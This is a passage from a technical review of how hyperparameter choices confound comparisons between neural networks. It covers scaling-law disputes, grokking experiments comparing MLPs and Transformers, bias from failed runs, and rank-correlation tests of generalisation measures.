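The last row uses a constant learning rate, so the fair starting point for the tuning step is 0.602. On RefinedWeb, tuning therefore accounts for a drop of 0.105, warmup for 0.104 and compute counting for 0.129. Applying the corrections in a different order could change these shares. Schedule decay, which was Hoffmann's explanation, had little effect.

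Warmup and optimiser tuning are hyperparameter confounds because both shared settings harmed the small models more than the large ones, which made each increase in size seem more valuable than it was. Correcting either improved the loss by up to 0.5 at small scale but hardly at all at large scale. Porian and colleagues tuned only on smaller models, trained on 20 tokens per weight, which is close to the best ratio under Hoffmann's rule. This could have biased their result towards Hoffmann's, but they argue the effect is small because their original settings already suited longer runs.

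Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the gap to how weights are counted. Kaplan's team left out the embedding weights, which make up about half of a model with 20 million weights but very little of a large one. Pearce and Song left those weights out of Hoffmann's fitted formula, restricted it to Kaplan's range of sizes, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five very small models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all weights and 0.74 without the embeddings. Changing the optimisation scheme made less difference. However, they set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, so their account leaves out part of the gap that Porian's team traced to warmup.

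Both teams supported Hoffmann's exponent, but his formula for the loss has since come into question. It adds one term for model size and another for data, which means that the benefit of a larger model is the same however much text it reads. In August 2026, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, proposed

$$\text{loss} = \left(\frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right)^{k} + E,$$

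which is Hoffmann's formula when $k = 1$. Any other $k$ makes model size and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's formula. They fitted both formulas to two sets of training runs. In predicting the loss of models larger than those used for fitting, the average error fell from 1.48% to 0.47% on one set and from 0.83% to 0.39% on the other. For runs with both a larger model and more data, it fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on their own set but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on the other.

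Videau and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size for their own runs according to model size and amount of data, to avoid mistaking poor tuning for an effect of scale. The choice between the two formulas matters in practice because their predictions of the best ratio of text to weights differ by a factor of 100 at the largest computing budgets.

### Depth and the components that come with it

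Even when each network has a suitable learning rate, a shallow network and a deep one usually differ in more than depth. Very deep networks are hard to train without residual connections or normalisation, and many recipes also use gradient clipping, which scales down the gradient when its norm exceeds a limit. If only the deep network uses these techniques, the comparison measures their effect together with that of depth.

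The ResNet experiment in the opening section avoids this by training both depths with and without shortcuts. Adding layers hurt accuracy without shortcuts and improved it with shortcuts, so depth and shortcuts interact. All four networks used the same learning rate and weight decay, which may explain part of the plain 34-layer network's worse result.

Normalisation also changes which learning rates are usable, as De and Smith found with 100-layer networks. If a researcher adds normalisation only to the deeper network and uses the same learning rate for both, the two networks differ in depth, block architecture and how well the learning rate suits them.

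The effect of a gradient clipping limit depends on the network's depth. In the chain of weights, each weight has a gradient of 0.2, so the whole gradient has length $0.2\sqrt L$, which is 0.28 at $L = 2$ and 1.13 at $L = 32$. With a limit of 0.1 and the original learning rate of 0.5, the shallow chain's output moves to 0.93 and the deep chain's to 0.75. The deep chain now ends closer to the target of 0.8 than the shallow one, whereas without clipping it ended much further away. Clipping acted as a lower learning rate for the deeper network, but it does not replace a depth rule, because the change in the output still grows as $\sqrt L$ when the limit applies to every step.

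The block multipliers in Depth-μP and CompleteP raise a similar question because they change the function the network computes as well as its training. Each multiplier equals 1 at the depth where the researcher tuned the settings, so the shallow network needs no change. But the comparison then measures the effect of depth with that scaling, and the result may not apply to unscaled networks, including those in the grokking experiments described next.

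## A case in detail: Transformers, MLPs and depth in grokking experiments

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. A network reaches almost perfect training accuracy early, does badly on unseen examples for thousands more steps, and then improves on them quite suddenly. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in small Transformers that learned arithmetic tables. Later researchers asked whether some architectures grok sooner than others. Their comparisons are a good test case for hyperparameter confounds because the delay depends strongly on weight decay, and researchers usually train MLPs and Transformers with different weight decay and optimisers.

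The usual task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by 97. For 60 and 50, the sum is 110, so the answer is 13. There are only 97² = 9,409 possible pairs, so a researcher can train on some of them and test on all the rest.

A network can fit the training pairs by memorising them, which does not help it answer new pairs, or by learning a method that works for every pair. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a Transformer that had grokked and found that it used sines and cosines to represent numbers as positions on a circle, and added them by combining their angles. Adding 97 is a full turn, so combining the angles gives the remainder directly. In many explanations of grokking, memorising takes larger weights than the general method does, so weight decay slowly moves the network towards the general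 method.

### The comparison by Manir and Rupa

In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) set out to separate the effects of architecture, depth, activation function and weight decay. They trained every network on the same 20% of the pairs (1,882) and tested it on the other 7,527. They defined the delay as the number of steps from when training accuracy first reached 99% to when test accuracy did. In their first run, a two-layer MLP fitted the training set by step 1,000 and passed 99% on the test set at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps.

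Before the jump, that network's test accuracy stayed near 20%. Manir and Rupa describe this as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%. The accuracy is probably higher because the MLP adds the learned representations of the two numbers before processing them, so it gives the same answer for 60 + 50 and 50 + 60. About a fifth of the test pairs are training pairs in reverse order, and the MLP answers those correctly as soon as it has memorised the training set. The Transformer receives the two numbers in marked positions and has to learn that their order does not matter. The MLP's advantage is part of its architecture, so tuning would not remove it.

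The main comparison used a one-layer Transformer and a four-layer MLP, with these recipes:

| Setting | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 512 | 512 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | SGD, momentum 0.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Gradient clipping | Yes | No |
| Weight decay, customary | 1.0 | 0.0005 |
| Weight decay, chosen after a search | 5.0 | 0.001 |

The two recipes that Manir and Rupa call matched shared only the data and the width. Each network got the optimiser and learning rate usual for its kind, which makes this a customary-settings comparison. When they searched for the best weight decay for each network, it became a partly tuned comparison, with the optimiser and learning rate still fixed. They never trained the MLP with AdamW or the Transformer with SGD, so every ratio they report combines the effects of architecture and optimiser. They acknowledge that fully isolating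 architecture from optimisation remains an open problem.

### Four ratios for the same two architectures

Manir and Rupa give four values for how much longer the Transformer's delay was than the MLP's. The last column compares each gap with its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a difference between two averages. The comparison uses the averages and standard deviations they report for five seeds per network.

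| Comparison | Transformer delay | MLP delay | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier runs with mismatched settings | – | – | 2.18 | – |
| Customary settings | 50,800 | 45,600 | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Chosen weight decay for each | 50,800 | 26,800 | 1.90 | 1.4 |
| Chosen weight decay, multiplication | 35,200 | 24,800 | 1.42 | 1.3 |

The paper attributes the ratio of 2.18 to a learning rate and weight decay that did not suit the Transformer, but it does not list the values. The fall to 1.11 is the basis for its headline claim that the gap between Transformers and MLPs largely disappears once the settings match. That explanation is plausible, but chance may have contributed to the fall, because the Transformer's delays vary a lot. For the Transformer with λ = 1.0, the paper reports an average delay of 50,800 steps over five seeds, another of 44,000 over three seeds, and a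 delay of 58,000 in a single run.

The 1.90 ratio, which Manir and Rupa call their definitive comparison, reflects tuning that helped only the MLP. They chose λ = 5.0 for the Transformer because it gave the shortest average delay, 24,000 steps, in a trial with three seeds. With five seeds the average was 50,800, exactly the same as for λ = 1.0. The ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.90 only because the MLP's delay fell from 45,600 to 26,800 steps. Holding back the slower network would widen the gap, so their claim that λ = 1.0 had held the Transformer back does not explain why the earlier gap was small.

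The trial results for the Transformer also look too noisy to identify a best value.

| Transformer weight decay | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Average delay | – | 202,667 | 35,333 | 44,000 | 65,333 | 24,000 |

From 0.5 upwards, the delay rises twice and then falls. A real optimum would normally appear as a dip with longer delays on both sides. The best value was also the largest tested, so a better one could lie beyond it.

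If the two networks were equally fast, a gap of at least 1.4 standard errors between groups of five would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The multiplication experiment found a gap in the same direction, and together the two results make a moderate advantage for the MLP more likely than either does alone. The difference in consistency is clearer, since the standard deviation of the Transformer's delay was four to six times the MLP's in all three comparisons with reported runs. Manir and Rupa attribute this to instabilities in attention-based networks, but AdamW could also be the cause.

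### Weight decay on a comparable scale

The best values of λ were 5.0 for the Transformer and 0.001 for the MLP, and Manir and Rupa conclude that the Transformer needs 5,000 times stronger weight decay. The two models used different optimisers, so the per-step shrinkage, roughly the learning rate times λ, gives a better comparison. The shrinkage is 0.001 × 5.0 = 0.005 for the Transformer and 0.03 × 0.001 = 0.00003 for the MLP, a ratio of about 170. Momentum of 0.9 makes the MLP's shrinkage about ten times larger, which lowers the ratio to about 17.

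The Transformer can grok with much less than 17 times the MLP's best per-step shrinkage. At λ = 0.5, its shrinkage was 0.0005 per step, only 1.7 times the MLP's best, and it grokked on all three seeds with an average delay of 35,333 steps. It also grokked on every seed at a third of the MLP's best shrinkage, though much more slowly.

The MLP's results follow a simple rule that Manir and Rupa do not mention. The learning rate was 0.03 throughout, and each row covers three seeds.

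| MLP weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Average delay | λ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 388,000 | 19.4 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 220,000 | 22.0 |
| 0.0005 | 3 | 45,333 | 22.7 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 25,333 | 25.3 |
| 0.002 | 0, never fitted the training data | – | – |

The delay is roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay λ, since their product stays between 19 and 25 while λ rises twentyfold. At λ = 0.00001, this relationship implies a delay of about 2.2 million steps, but Manir and Rupa stopped after 400,000. They take the failure at that value as evidence that too little weight decay prevents generalisation, but their runs may have been too short.

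Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, offer an explanation for this rule. Their theory covers networks whose output scales as a fixed power $D$ of the overall size of the weights, with a squared-error loss and coupled decay. They split the correct answers into components and show that, once the network has fitted its training data, weight decay leaves part of each component unlearned. That part is the fraction

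$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda + D\lambda},$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how easily small weight changes can move the output along that component, and λ is the decay strength after adjusting for how the loss is averaged. With $D = 2$, a component with $\Lambda = 18\lambda$ keeps 10% of its error and one with $\Lambda = 2\lambda$ keeps 50%. The remaining error continues to change the network's internal features, and this slowly strengthens the components that the task requires. Progress per step is proportional to the learning rate times λ, so the number of steps before test accuracy rises is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$.

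To test the theory, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 one-hidden-layer MLPs on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 decay strengths. The timing of grokking followed $1/(\eta\lambda)$ across the region where the networks grokked. They note that simple linear models, which have no features to learn, can follow the same rule, so the timing alone does not confirm their mechanism.

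Their map also has a boundary at strong decay, beyond which networks can't fit the training data. According to the theory, the value of λ at this boundary hardly depends on the learning rate, because SGD with coupled decay minimises the loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda$ times the squared norm of the weights. The learning rate affects how fast the network approaches the minimum but not where the minimum is. If the penalty is so strong that the network at the minimum no longer fits the data, changing the learning rate can't help. Matching per-step shrinkage therefore makes sense when comparing delays, but it does not equalise the risk that decay prevents fitting.

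### Training both networks with the same optimiser

Manir and Rupa gave each architecture its own optimiser because they held that Transformers need AdamW with strong decay to grok reliably. Pracher and colleagues trained 1,890 one-block Transformers with plain SGD and coupled decay and found grokking across a broad band of settings, which shows that a Transformer can grok without AdamW. The delay again followed $1/(\eta\lambda)$, although a Transformer does not meet the theory's assumptions. These results may not carry over to modulo 97, because the task was smaller, with 368 training pairs out of 529, and the loss was squared error.

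MLPs can also grok with AdamW. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) trains both an MLP and a Transformer on addition modulo 113 with AdamW, λ = 1.0 and the same batch size. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trains several architectures on half of the pairs modulo 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. For each architecture, Verma estimates the decay strength at which grokking begins by fitting a curve to the share of runs that grok within 10,000 epochs.

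| Architecture | Threshold λ for addition |
|---|---|
| MLP, 4 layers | 0.0511 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 0.0365 |
| Transformer, 4 layers | 0.0158 |
| Mamba, 4 layers | 0.0144 |

With the same optimiser and learning rate, the MLP's threshold was about three times as high as the Transformer's. Pooling four arithmetic operations gave lower Transformer thresholds, 0.0077 for a small network and 0.0128 for a larger one, which widens the difference. Manir and Rupa found the opposite order, with the Transformer's best λ far above the MLP's.

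Verma's experiment also shows how much a same-settings comparison can depend on the chosen value of λ. At λ = 0.03, all ten Mamba runs grokked, two of ten LSTM runs did, and no MLP run did. At λ = 0.07, all ten runs of each architecture grokked. A researcher who tried only λ = 0.03 would have concluded that the MLP cannot grok.

The thresholds still reflect more than each architecture's need for weight decay. Every run had the same time limit, so if the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, a network that takes three times as many steps at a given decay will have a threshold about three times as high. Verma also did not tune the learning rate for each architecture, and the LSTM had 7.7 million weights while the small Transformer had 0.8 million. Verma therefore recommends finding the decay threshold again for each architecture.

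Changing the optimiser alone can alter grokking time by about as much as changing the architecture. Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, trained one Transformer design on several arithmetic tasks with AdamW and with Muon, an optimiser that equalises the size of each update across directions in a weight matrix. The average time to grok was 153 epochs with AdamW and 103 with Muon, a ratio of 1.5. They gave both optimisers equivalent weight decay but report no separate learning-rate search for each, so part of the gap may reflect how well the settings suited each optimiser.

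### Depth and weight decay

Manir and Rupa also compared MLPs of different depths. The two-layer MLP grokked in most runs, the four-layer MLP never did, and an eight-layer MLP with residual connections and normalisation grokked in three of five runs. They conclude that deeper networks need such components to grok, but the results for four-layer MLPs with different settings in their other experiments point to a different cause.

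| Layers | Width | Learning rate | λ | Added components | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | None | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | None | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 512 | 0.01 | 0.002 | Residual connections, layer normalisation, clipping | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.03 | 0.002 | None | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.03 | 0.001 | None | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | None | 5 of 5 |

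The plain four-layer MLP grokked in every run at λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.0005. At λ = 0.002 it failed with both widths and both learning rates, as one would expect if the limit on fitting depends mainly on λ. Only the decay changes in the last three rows, so the difference in outcome at width 512 comes from the decay alone.

In Manir and Rupa's tables, none of the four-layer network's five runs at width 256 reached 99% training accuracy, so the network had not memorised the training set. This contradicts their suggestion that it was stuck in its memorised solution. The explanation they give in a later section is better, that the weight decay was too strong for this network to fit its data.

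The same weight decay may affect a deeper MLP more, because without normalisation the output shrinks once for every weight matrix. A two-layer MLP of this kind has four matrices, including the embedding and the output layer, so shrinking each by a tenth cuts its output to about 0.66 of its original size. A four-layer MLP has six, so its output falls to about 0.53. Depth and weight decay would then interact, and a comparison of depths at one λ would mostly measure which network tolerates that λ.

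The eight-layer network differs from the others in depth, width, residual connections, normalisation and clipping, so its partial success can't show which of these helped. To find out, Manir and Rupa would have needed to test a plain eight-layer MLP and shallow MLPs with the same added components, choosing λ separately for each.

Verma reports a similar pattern in Transformers. At λ = 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.001, a four-layer network with 0.8 million weights grokked reliably. A 12-layer network with 85 million weights had collapsed by epoch 3,000, with all its attention heads behaving identically. Depth and width both changed while the recipe stayed the same, so the collapse may be due more to the recipe than to the size of the network.

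### Runs that never grok

In the depth experiment, the average delay was 72,000 steps for two layers and 33,333 for eight, so the deeper network looks more than twice as fast. But Manir and Rupa averaged only the runs that grokked, leaving out one of the five two-layer runs and two of the five eight-layer runs. The omitted runs had not grokked within 400,000 steps, so their delays are longer than any in the averages, and leaving them out makes both networks look faster. This bias can grow with the number of failed runs.

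The two-layer runs had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth run never grokked. If the experiment had stopped after 200,000 steps, the slowest run would also have counted as a failure, and the average delay among the runs that grokked would have dropped from 72,000 to 26,000 steps. The same network would have looked almost three times as fast only because the experiment was shorter.

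Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends before every patient has had the event of interest. They know only a lower limit on the time for each remaining patient, and they call these observations censored. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) explains that survival analysis uses censored observations instead of discarding them, and *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) warns that discarding them introduces significant bias.

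The simplest remedy is to report the median and count every failed run's delay as longer than the rest. Another is to give each failed run the longest delay it could have shown. All the failed runs in this comparison had fitted the training data by step 2,000, so that delay is 398,000 steps, and the resulting average is a lower limit on the true one.

| Network | Runs that grokked | Average of those runs | Median of all five | Average of all five |
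|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 4 of 5 | 72,000 | 32,000 | At least 137,200 |
| 8 layers | 3 of 5 | 33,333 | 48,000 | At least 179,200 |

Both remedies reverse the order, and the two-layer network now looks faster. With five runs each, though, neither order is reliable.

A good report gives the number of runs that grokked, the time limit, and the individual delays or their median. If more than half the runs fail, the median is longer than the limit. A plot of the share of runs that have not yet grokked at each step shows all of this. Runs that never fitted the training data need a separate count, because they have no grokking delay and failed for a different reason. Manir and Rupa state how many runs failed and list individual results for their main comparisons, so readers can check their averages. The protocol for a 48-layer Transformer in *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning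 in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also includes the fraction of runs that grok at each decay strength and the spread of their grokking times.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) also shows why it matters how many runs grokked. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of one weight matrix in a Transformer (the number of independent directions it can use). With the tightest limit, one of five runs grokked, at step 12,500. All five runs of the unrestricted control grokked, at step 14,100 on average. The limit prevented grokking in four of five runs, but a reader who saw only the average steps would think it had sped grokking up.

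The share of runs that grok is itself uncertain when there are few seeds. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a Transformer with only 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10 and counted a run as grokked if its test accuracy reached 70%. The share of runs that grokked was 20% at λ = 0, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and 0% at λ = 1.0.

Ootani also repeated 300 runs with the same seeds and settings but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the rounding errors. The outcome changed in 49 of the 300 runs, though the total that grokked changed little, from 74 to 81. A few earlier runs had suggested that the thread count and the type of processor strongly affected grokking, but both effects disappeared in paired comparisons across many seeds. With five runs per network, a result of four against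 three is therefore almost no evidence that one network groks more often than the other.

### Activation functions

Manir and Rupa compared three activation functions in the four-layer MLP. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, GELU is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off for large inputs. The table gives the runs that grokked and their average delay.

| Activation | Addition, λ = 0.002, width 256 | Addition, λ = 0.0005, width 512 | Multiplication, λ = 0.001, width 512 |
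|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 45,600 | 5 of 5, 24,400 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, 266,000 | 5 of 5, 196,800 | 5 of 5, 93,200 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5, 242,667 | 2 of 5, 188,000 | 3 of 5, 102,667 |

GELU ranked last in the first column and best in the second. Two researchers who each tested only one of these settings would have reported opposite conclusions. Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to an interaction between activation function and weight decay. This is plausible, since GELU could not fit the data at λ = 0.002 in the decay sweep. But between the first two columns the learning rate also rose from 0.01 to 0.03 and the width doubled, so the table does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

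The tanh results show the effect of dropping failed runs from the average. Between the first two settings, the average delay on addition fell from 242,667 to 188,000 steps, but the number of runs that grokked also fell, from three to two. More than half the runs failed at the second setting, so the median delay across all runs was longer than the time limit.

GELU's lead over ReLU is more robust. GELU was 4.3 times as fast on addition at λ = 0.0005 and 3.8 times as fast on multiplication at λ = 0.001. In a separate experiment, Manir and Rupa report that GELU was 6.9 times as fast, but they compared GELU at λ = 0.001 with ReLU at λ = 0.0005. Stronger decay shortens the delay, so this comparison favored GELU. Their single runs at λ = 0.0005 took 54,000 steps for GELU and 180,000 for ReLU, a ratio of 3.3. They tuned the decay only for GELU, and ReLU might do better at a value they did not try.

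### Matching the per-step shrinkage

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether a difference between an MLP and a Transformer remained after they matched the per-step shrinkage. They were interested in the kind of solution each network learns as well as its speed. For each weight matrix, they found the smallest number of directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. In the Transformer, this number fell from 27–53 to 8–13 across the matrices as the network grokked. In the MLP, it stayed above 120 out of 128.

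Both networks used AdamW, but the MLP was trained with squared-error loss and a λ of 0.01, and the Transformer with cross-entropy loss and a λ of 1.0. Mehendale and Chopra therefore retrained the MLP with cross-entropy. The count was still about 120 just after the network grokked and fell to about 70 only much later.

They then raised the MLP's decay until its per-step shrinkage matched the Transformer's, 0.001. The MLP now reached 95% test accuracy at step 2,300 instead of step 10,100, but the count ended at 118. Matching the decay therefore sped up grokking but did not remove the structural difference. With even stronger decay, the MLP failed to learn.

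Mehendale and Chopra attribute the remaining difference to the architecture. The Transformer's embedding uses about four frequencies, each of which needs a sine and a cosine, so its later layers receive information in only about eight directions. The MLP takes the two numbers directly as input and spreads its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies. The matched comparison supports this explanation, but the matching is incomplete because the cross-entropy MLP had a learning rate ten times the Transformer's. At the lower rate, it rarely grokked within 100,000 steps.

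Weight decay's effect on grokking speed was also less universal than Manir and Rupa's results suggest. With the squared-error loss, Mehendale and Chopra's MLP grokked without any weight decay, and raising λ from 0 to 0.1 delayed grokking only from step 12,700 to step 13,400.

The way a programmer writes a weight matrix can be a confound. To limit a matrix's rank, researchers often write it as the product of two smaller matrices. Mehendale and Chopra found that writing the MLP's first matrix as a product, without limiting its rank, cut the grokking time from 12,483 steps to 1,667. The same change to a matrix in the Transformer raised it from 10,500 steps to 14,100. Limiting the MLP's rank slowed grokking compared with the unrestricted product, but a comparison with the original network would wrongly make the limit appear to speed it up.

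### Normalisation and the scale of the output

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, studied a smaller design change, the position of layer normalisation in a one-layer Transformer. With the same optimiser settings and five seeds per design, the network grokked fastest with normalisation only at the input to the MLP block. Normalising the inputs to both the MLP block and the attention layer came second, normalising only the attention layer's input came third, and using no normalisation came fourth. With normalisation only on the inputs that determine the attention weights, the network did not generalise within 10,000 epochs.

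All of these networks that generalised eventually learned similar periodic representations. Singh and colleagues argue that without normalisation the MLP block can use the size of its input as a shortcut for memorising. When they tested this by removing the size information from the block's input during training, the training loss rose sharply while the network was still memorising. So the size of the input does matter, but normalisation also changes how weight decay and the learning rate act on the weights before it. Because every design had the same settings, the experiment can't show how much of the speed difference would remain after tuning each one.

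The same study found a confound in a method for testing a theory of grokking. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues had proposed that grokking is a change from lazy training, in which a network fits the data while its internal features barely move, to rich training, in which the features change. They controlled how lazy training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant α, with larger values making it lazier. With squared error and SGD, the gradient then grows roughly as α², with one factor of α coming from the error and the other from the derivative of the output. To keep the step size the same, they divided the learning rate by α².

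Singh and colleagues show that this correction doesn't work with AdamW and cross-entropy. AdamW cancels the scale of the gradient, so the step size is already about the same for every α, and dividing η by α² makes it vary with α. The per-step weight shrinkage in PyTorch's AdamW changes by the same factor. Both the step and the shrinkage fall to a quarter at α = 2 and quadruple at α = 0.5.

With the correction, networks with a larger α grokked later, as the theory of lazy training predicts, but with a fixed learning rate of 0.001 they grokked sooner. Singh and colleagues conclude that the later grokking came from the learning rate and weight decay, and they attribute the earlier grokking to α changing how sharply the network's outputs turn into probabilities. Their criticism applies to using this method with AdamW and does not overturn the original experiments with squared error and SGD, where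 the correction works as intended. They also found that their Transformers' features changed throughout training, including before test accuracy improved, when a lazy network's features would have stayed nearly fixed.

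## Confounds in studies of why networks generalise

Most of the earlier confounds distorted a ranking of networks, but dividing the learning rate by α² distorted the test of a theory. Researchers who want to explain generalisation often look for a property of the trained network that rises and falls with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. A hyperparameter that affects both the property and the gap can make the property seem to explain the gap when it doesn't.

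### Measures that track a hyperparameter

A generalisation measure is a number that researchers calculate from a trained network and its training data to predict the generalisation gap. Examples include the overall size of the weights and sharpness, which is high if small changes to the weights make the training loss rise steeply.

Suppose a measure depends only on the learning rate, and the gap depends only on depth.

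| Depth | Learning rate | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 40 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 |

A researcher who always trains deep networks at 0.1 and shallow ones at 0.01 sees only the top two rows. In those rows the measure predicts the gap perfectly, and the researcher may conclude that deep networks generalise better because their measure is low. When the bottom two rows are included, the link disappears, because the average gap is 7 points whether the measure is 10 or 40.

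Kendall's rank correlation, τ, quantifies this. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap, −1 if it has the smaller gap, and 0 for a tie. τ is the average score over all pairs. The top two rows form one pair, which agrees, so τ is 1. The four rows form six pairs, of which one agrees, one disagrees and four tie, so τ is 0.

Training every combination does not fully solve the problem. A label that equals 1 at depth 8 and 2 at depth 2 contains only the depth, but using it in place of the measure still gives a τ of 0.67, because four of the six pairs agree and two tie.

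To expose such measures, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, introduced the granulated Kendall coefficient. For each hyperparameter $i$, they calculate τ within small groups of networks that differ only in $i$, and average over the groups to get $\psi_i$. The overall score is

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of hyperparameters. The depth label has a ψ of 1 for depth and 0 for the learning rate, so its Ψ is 0.5. With seven hyperparameters, it would get at most 1/7, or about 0.14. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, a measure that captured depth and otherwise guessed would have had a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

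They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser), which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second dataset, of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000. The same learning rate has different effects with different optimisers, so they chose separate values for each one, from 0.01 to 0.1 for SGD with momentum and from 0.0001 to 0.001 for Adam.

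Each run stopped at a training loss of about 0.01 instead of after a fixed number of epochs. With a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. Even the small remaining differences in loss had a Kendall's τ of 0.149 with the gap.

The table shows some of the more than 40 measures. The spectral measure is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path through the network, then sums these products over all paths. Sharpness here reflects how small a worst-case change to the weights, relative to the size of each weight, raises the training error to 10%. For reference, the last row ranks the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points.

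| Measure | ψ for depth | ψ for learning rate | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.909 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral measure | −0.908 | −0.665 | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Size of the weights | 0.330 | 0.174 | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.049 | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness | 0.824 | 0.762 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.717 | 0.536 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The path norm shows why Ψ is useful. Its τ is barely higher than that of the measure based only on depth, but its Ψ is almost three times as high, so its predictive power doesn't come from depth alone. Sharpness was the best predictor overall. The spectral measure comes from a theoretical bound in which larger values allow a larger generalisation gap, but networks with larger values had smaller gaps.

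### Testing whether a measure adds information

A measure can have a high Ψ without affecting the generalisation gap. For example, increasing the learning rate may lower both sharpness and the gap through separate mechanisms, and the two would still be perfectly correlated across networks that differ only in learning rate.

Jiang and colleagues therefore added a test based on conditional mutual information. For any pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which one has the higher measure and $V_g$ which one has the larger gap. Let $S$ be a set of hyperparameters and $U_S$ their values in the two networks. The score is

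$$\mathcal{K}(\mu) = \min_{|S|\le 2}\ \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)}.$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about which gap is larger when the values in $S$ are known. The numerator is the part of that uncertainty that the measure removes. The ratio is 1 if the measure removes all of the uncertainty and 0 if it removes none. Taking the minimum over all sets of up to two hyperparameters scores a measure only on what it adds to the set that gives the lowest ratio.

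The number of weights correctly scored zero, because in these networks it depends only on depth and width. Sharpness had the highest score at 0.054, compared with 0.164 for the true gap plus noise. The spectral measure scored 0.036 despite its wrong sign, because mutual information ignores direction. The spectral measure's ratio was between 0.20 and 0.28 when $S$ contained any one hyperparameter other than depth, but 0.08 when $S$ contained depth, so most of its predictive power came from depth.

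*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out limits of the test. If three or more hyperparameters influence both the measure and the gap, conditioning on two leaves some confounding. Conditioning on all of them doesn't help, because together they almost completely determine the measure and the gap, so the information between the two falls to zero.

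### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite and colleagues objected more fundamentally to averaging. A theory that predicts the effect of depth in most networks but reverses it in others is wrong about the others, and an average hides this. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter and calculated how often a measure $C$ gets the direction of the change in the gap $G$ wrong:

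$$\text{sign-error} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \operatorname{sgn}(G'-G)\,\operatorname{sgn}(C'-C)\,\big].$$

The sign-error is 0 if the measure is always right, ½ if it does as well as a coin flip, and 1 if it is always wrong. It is an average over the 100 pairs of runs that come from comparing two settings with ten seeds each. The measure's final score is its worst sign-error across all pairs of settings.

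The study varied learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size across 1,000 combinations and 10,000 runs. All 24 measures had a worst sign-error of 1, so each was wrong on every seed for at least one pair of settings. Most measures handled changes in training-set size well but did much worse with changes in depth and width, the two architectural changes in the study. An explanation of why deeper or wider networks generalise is therefore poorly supported if it relies on one of these measures alone.

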